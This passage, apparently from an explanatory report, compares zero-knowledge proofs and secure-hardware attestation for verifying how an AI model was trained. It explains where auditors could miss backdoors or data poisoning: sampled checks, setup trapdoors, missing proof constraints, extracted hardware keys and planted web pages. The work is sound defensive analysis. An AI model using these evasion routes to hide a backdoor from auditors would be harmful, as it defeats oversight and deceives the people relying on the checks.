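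Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving how well the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. Alder commits to its weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and Alder proves the committed model's results on them. Their prototype took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers on 512 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. The method is useful when the weights are secret, because Alder can't tune the model to the test. It doesn't show where the weights came from, and the auditor's texts are unlikely to contain an unknown trigger.

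### A blueprint for the largest models

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that a different design could bring the cost down to a few percent of training. They want governments to be able to check AI companies' claims about large training runs, for instance under an international agreement. The design has five parts:

1. The trainer makes its run repeatable bit for bit.
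2. Before training, it commits to the initial weights, the dataset and a description of the model and procedure. The description itself stays secret.
3. During training, it publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate values per layer in every step.
4. A device that the auditor owns hashes the traffic between the trainer's machines, which ties the commitments to something the trainer doesn't control.
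5. The auditor picks steps at random. The trainer reruns each one from stored weights and proves that a random sample of the values is correct and matches the published hashes.

The proof comes from a zkVM, a system that proves that a given program ran correctly. Unlike zkDL, it would check the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, including rounding, using about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

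Sampling makes the design affordable. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking every matrix product in one step would require 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations, which would take 1,024 GPUs about 174 years at their assumed speed. Checking 4,605 random entries of each product would take about 7 hours and cost $14,000.

A sample of 4,605 entries will almost certainly catch a trainer who falsified 1% of the entries, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰. If the trainer falsified only 0.02%, the share of weights in Pillar Security and Fujitsu's backdoor, the chance of detection would fall to about 60%. These odds apply only to steps the auditor picks, so the blueprint, like an ordinary spot-check, can miss poison packed into a few batches. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run, even with sampled entries, would cost $1.4 billion,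 14 times the training budget that Peigné and colleagues assume.

#### What has been measured

The phrase "is possible" in the paper's title is a forecast. Peigné and colleagues measured the overhead of making training repeatable, which was 1.6% to 8.2% for a Llama model with seven billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. They also timed early versions of the hashing. Their figures for proving times, prices and the total overhead for the 405-billion-weight model (2% to 10%) are estimates. They warn that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic, and they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years.

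The blueprint lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in real floating-point arithmetic. According to the blueprint, a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. zkDL and Kaizen proved backward passes, but for small networks and in other arithmetic. The blueprint also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include many of the largest models.

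Another difficulty is that chips occasionally compute a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné and colleagues expect between a hundred and a thousand such faults in a run of this size. A single fault looks the same as deliberate tampering, so an auditor would have to excuse a few mismatches to avoid sometimes rejecting an honest trainer, and this could let an attacker's changes through.

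### Secret numbers behind the proofs

Some proof systems depend on published parameters that could contain a hidden channel of their own. A common commitment scheme, KZG, uses a list of points on an elliptic curve,

G, τG, τ²G, …, τⁿG,

where τ is a secret number. To commit to the values a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, the prover uses the list to compute

C = (a₀ + a₁τ + a₂τ² + …) · G,

which doesn't require knowing τ. But somebody who does know τ can add τ to a₀ and subtract 1 from a₁ without changing C. They could commit to one set of values, switch to another later, and prove false claims that every verifier would accept. As with Dual EC, the published points look the same whether or not their author kept the secret.

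A set-up ceremony makes it unlikely that anyone knows τ. The first participant picks a secret τ₁, publishes the list for it and deletes the secret. The next picks τ₂ and multiplies the points in the list by 1, τ₂, τ₂² and so on, which gives the list for τ₁τ₂. Each participant also proves that they changed the list correctly. After m participants, the secret is

τ = τ₁ · τ₂ · … · τₘ,

and nobody can compute it unless all of them keep or leak their parts. One honest participant is enough, so Brook could take part itself.

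Other systems don't need a ceremony. zkDL uses the Hyrax commitment scheme, which needs only a list of unrelated points. A designer who secretly knew that one point was d times another could cheat as with τ, but anyone can rule this out if the points come from hashing a public seed. Peigné and colleagues' zkVM uses hash functions instead of such points, but Groth16, an optional outer layer that makes the proof more compact, does need a secret set-up. Akgül and colleagues' system uses hash trees to show that a document belongs to the dataset, and can use KZG to prove quotas, such as the share of each language. Before relying on a proof, Brook should find out which commitment scheme it uses and who took part in any ceremony.

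### How secure hardware records a training run

Secure hardware runs a program in an isolated part of the processor, a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Alder could use it like this:

1. Alder publishes its training program, and the processor hashes the program as it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The program reads the data, the seed and any starting weights, and hashes each of them.
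3. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement and the other hashes, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. This is the attestation.
5. Brook checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement against the published program, and the last hash against its own copy of the weights.

The result is like a signed provenance record, but the chip signs it instead of an Alder employee, so an engineer can't leave extra documents out of it. Akgül and colleagues describe a related idea, property cards, in which the hardware attests to facts about a model, such as the code and fixed settings used to train it. The hardware can also establish which data a trainer used if the program hashes its data and includes the hash in the attestation. They argue that hardware alone can't do this, which is true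 only if the attestation covers just the program.

Secure hardware is much faster than zero-knowledge proofs because the processor does the ordinary computation once and adds a signature, with no equations to prove. Xia and colleagues describe the method as fast. But a large training run uses many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so the protection has to cover all of them and the links between them. Peigné and colleagues say that NVIDIA's current secure mode can't continuously hash and attest the traffic between GPUs in one machine at the speed training requires. They expect chips designed for verification to take six to ten years.

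Researchers have also published physical attacks on secure hardware, including ones that recover signing keys by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory. Intel and AMD have replied that their products are not meant to resist such attacks. That is reasonable for a company that rents computers from a well-guarded data centre and fears other customers, but much less reassuring here, because a hostile Alder would own the machines and could take as long as it liked. Hosting the training at an independent data centre would help, although Brook would then have to trust the centre's staff.

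### What Brook has to trust

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | certain mathematical problems are hard, and the equations describe the training correctly | the manufacturer is honest, its chips have no serious flaws, and its keys stay secret |
| How a cheat could succeed | find a missing equation or learn a set-up secret | extract a key or obtain one from the manufacturer |
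| Extra cost | about 1,000 times the training for LoRA, probably more for a base model | small by comparison |

Zero-knowledge proofs are more dependable than secure hardware, but a proof system that lacks a necessary equation could accept false results. If its designers forgot the rule b · (b − 1) = 0, which restricts b to 0 or 1, a trainer could set b to −2. A ReLU with the input 10 would then output (1 + 2) × 10 = 30 instead of 10, and the proof would still pass. Anyone can look for such mistakes, since the verifier's program is normally public. Outsiders have no comparable way to inspect a chip, and only a few companies make suitable ones. Peigné and colleagues consider this a serious problem for international agreements, where one country may not trust another's manufacturers. Their own blueprint still depends partly on the physical device that records network traffic.

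The two methods can also support each other. Akgül and colleagues would use secure hardware to control access to the data and enforce the settings, and zero-knowledge proofs to verify the arithmetic. Stealing a hardware key would then not be enough to falsify the calculations.

### Private data can still be poisoned

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that such methods can show that an output came from a given program and input, and even that the input came from a particular website, but not that the website's content is correct. If Alder's dataset contains the planted web pages described earlier, Alder can still produce a valid proof or attestation for a backdoored model.

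The random numbers are an input too. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes existing protocols as proving a run that starts from the training data and a random seed. Such a proof doesn't rule out that the trainer privately searched for a favorable seed. Peigné and colleagues' design commits to the initial weights but doesn't yet prove how the trainer generated them, so doctored random numbers like those of Goldwasser and colleagues could pass. Alder would still have to draw its seed in public and prove that the initial weights came from it. Fine-tuning starts from a whole model, which both Akgül and colleagues' proof and a Training Witnesses certificate take as given.

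Secrecy can make this problem worse, because nobody outside Alder can search its data for the planted pages if it publishes only a commitment. An outsider might eventually find them if the data were public. The secret description in Peigné and colleagues' design has a similar drawback, because auditors can't inspect the network's structure for a built-in backdoor.

Proofs can replace some of this inspection. Akgül and colleagues' system can show that every training example came from an approved list of sources. Peigné and colleagues propose running a public classifier on a random sample of the data and proving that it flags less than a stated share. This would detect a common kind of unwanted text, but the sample would probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents. Alder could instead let a few trusted auditors search the full dataset under a confidentiality agreement and sign its hash.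 A proof or attestation would then show everyone else that Alder trained on that dataset.
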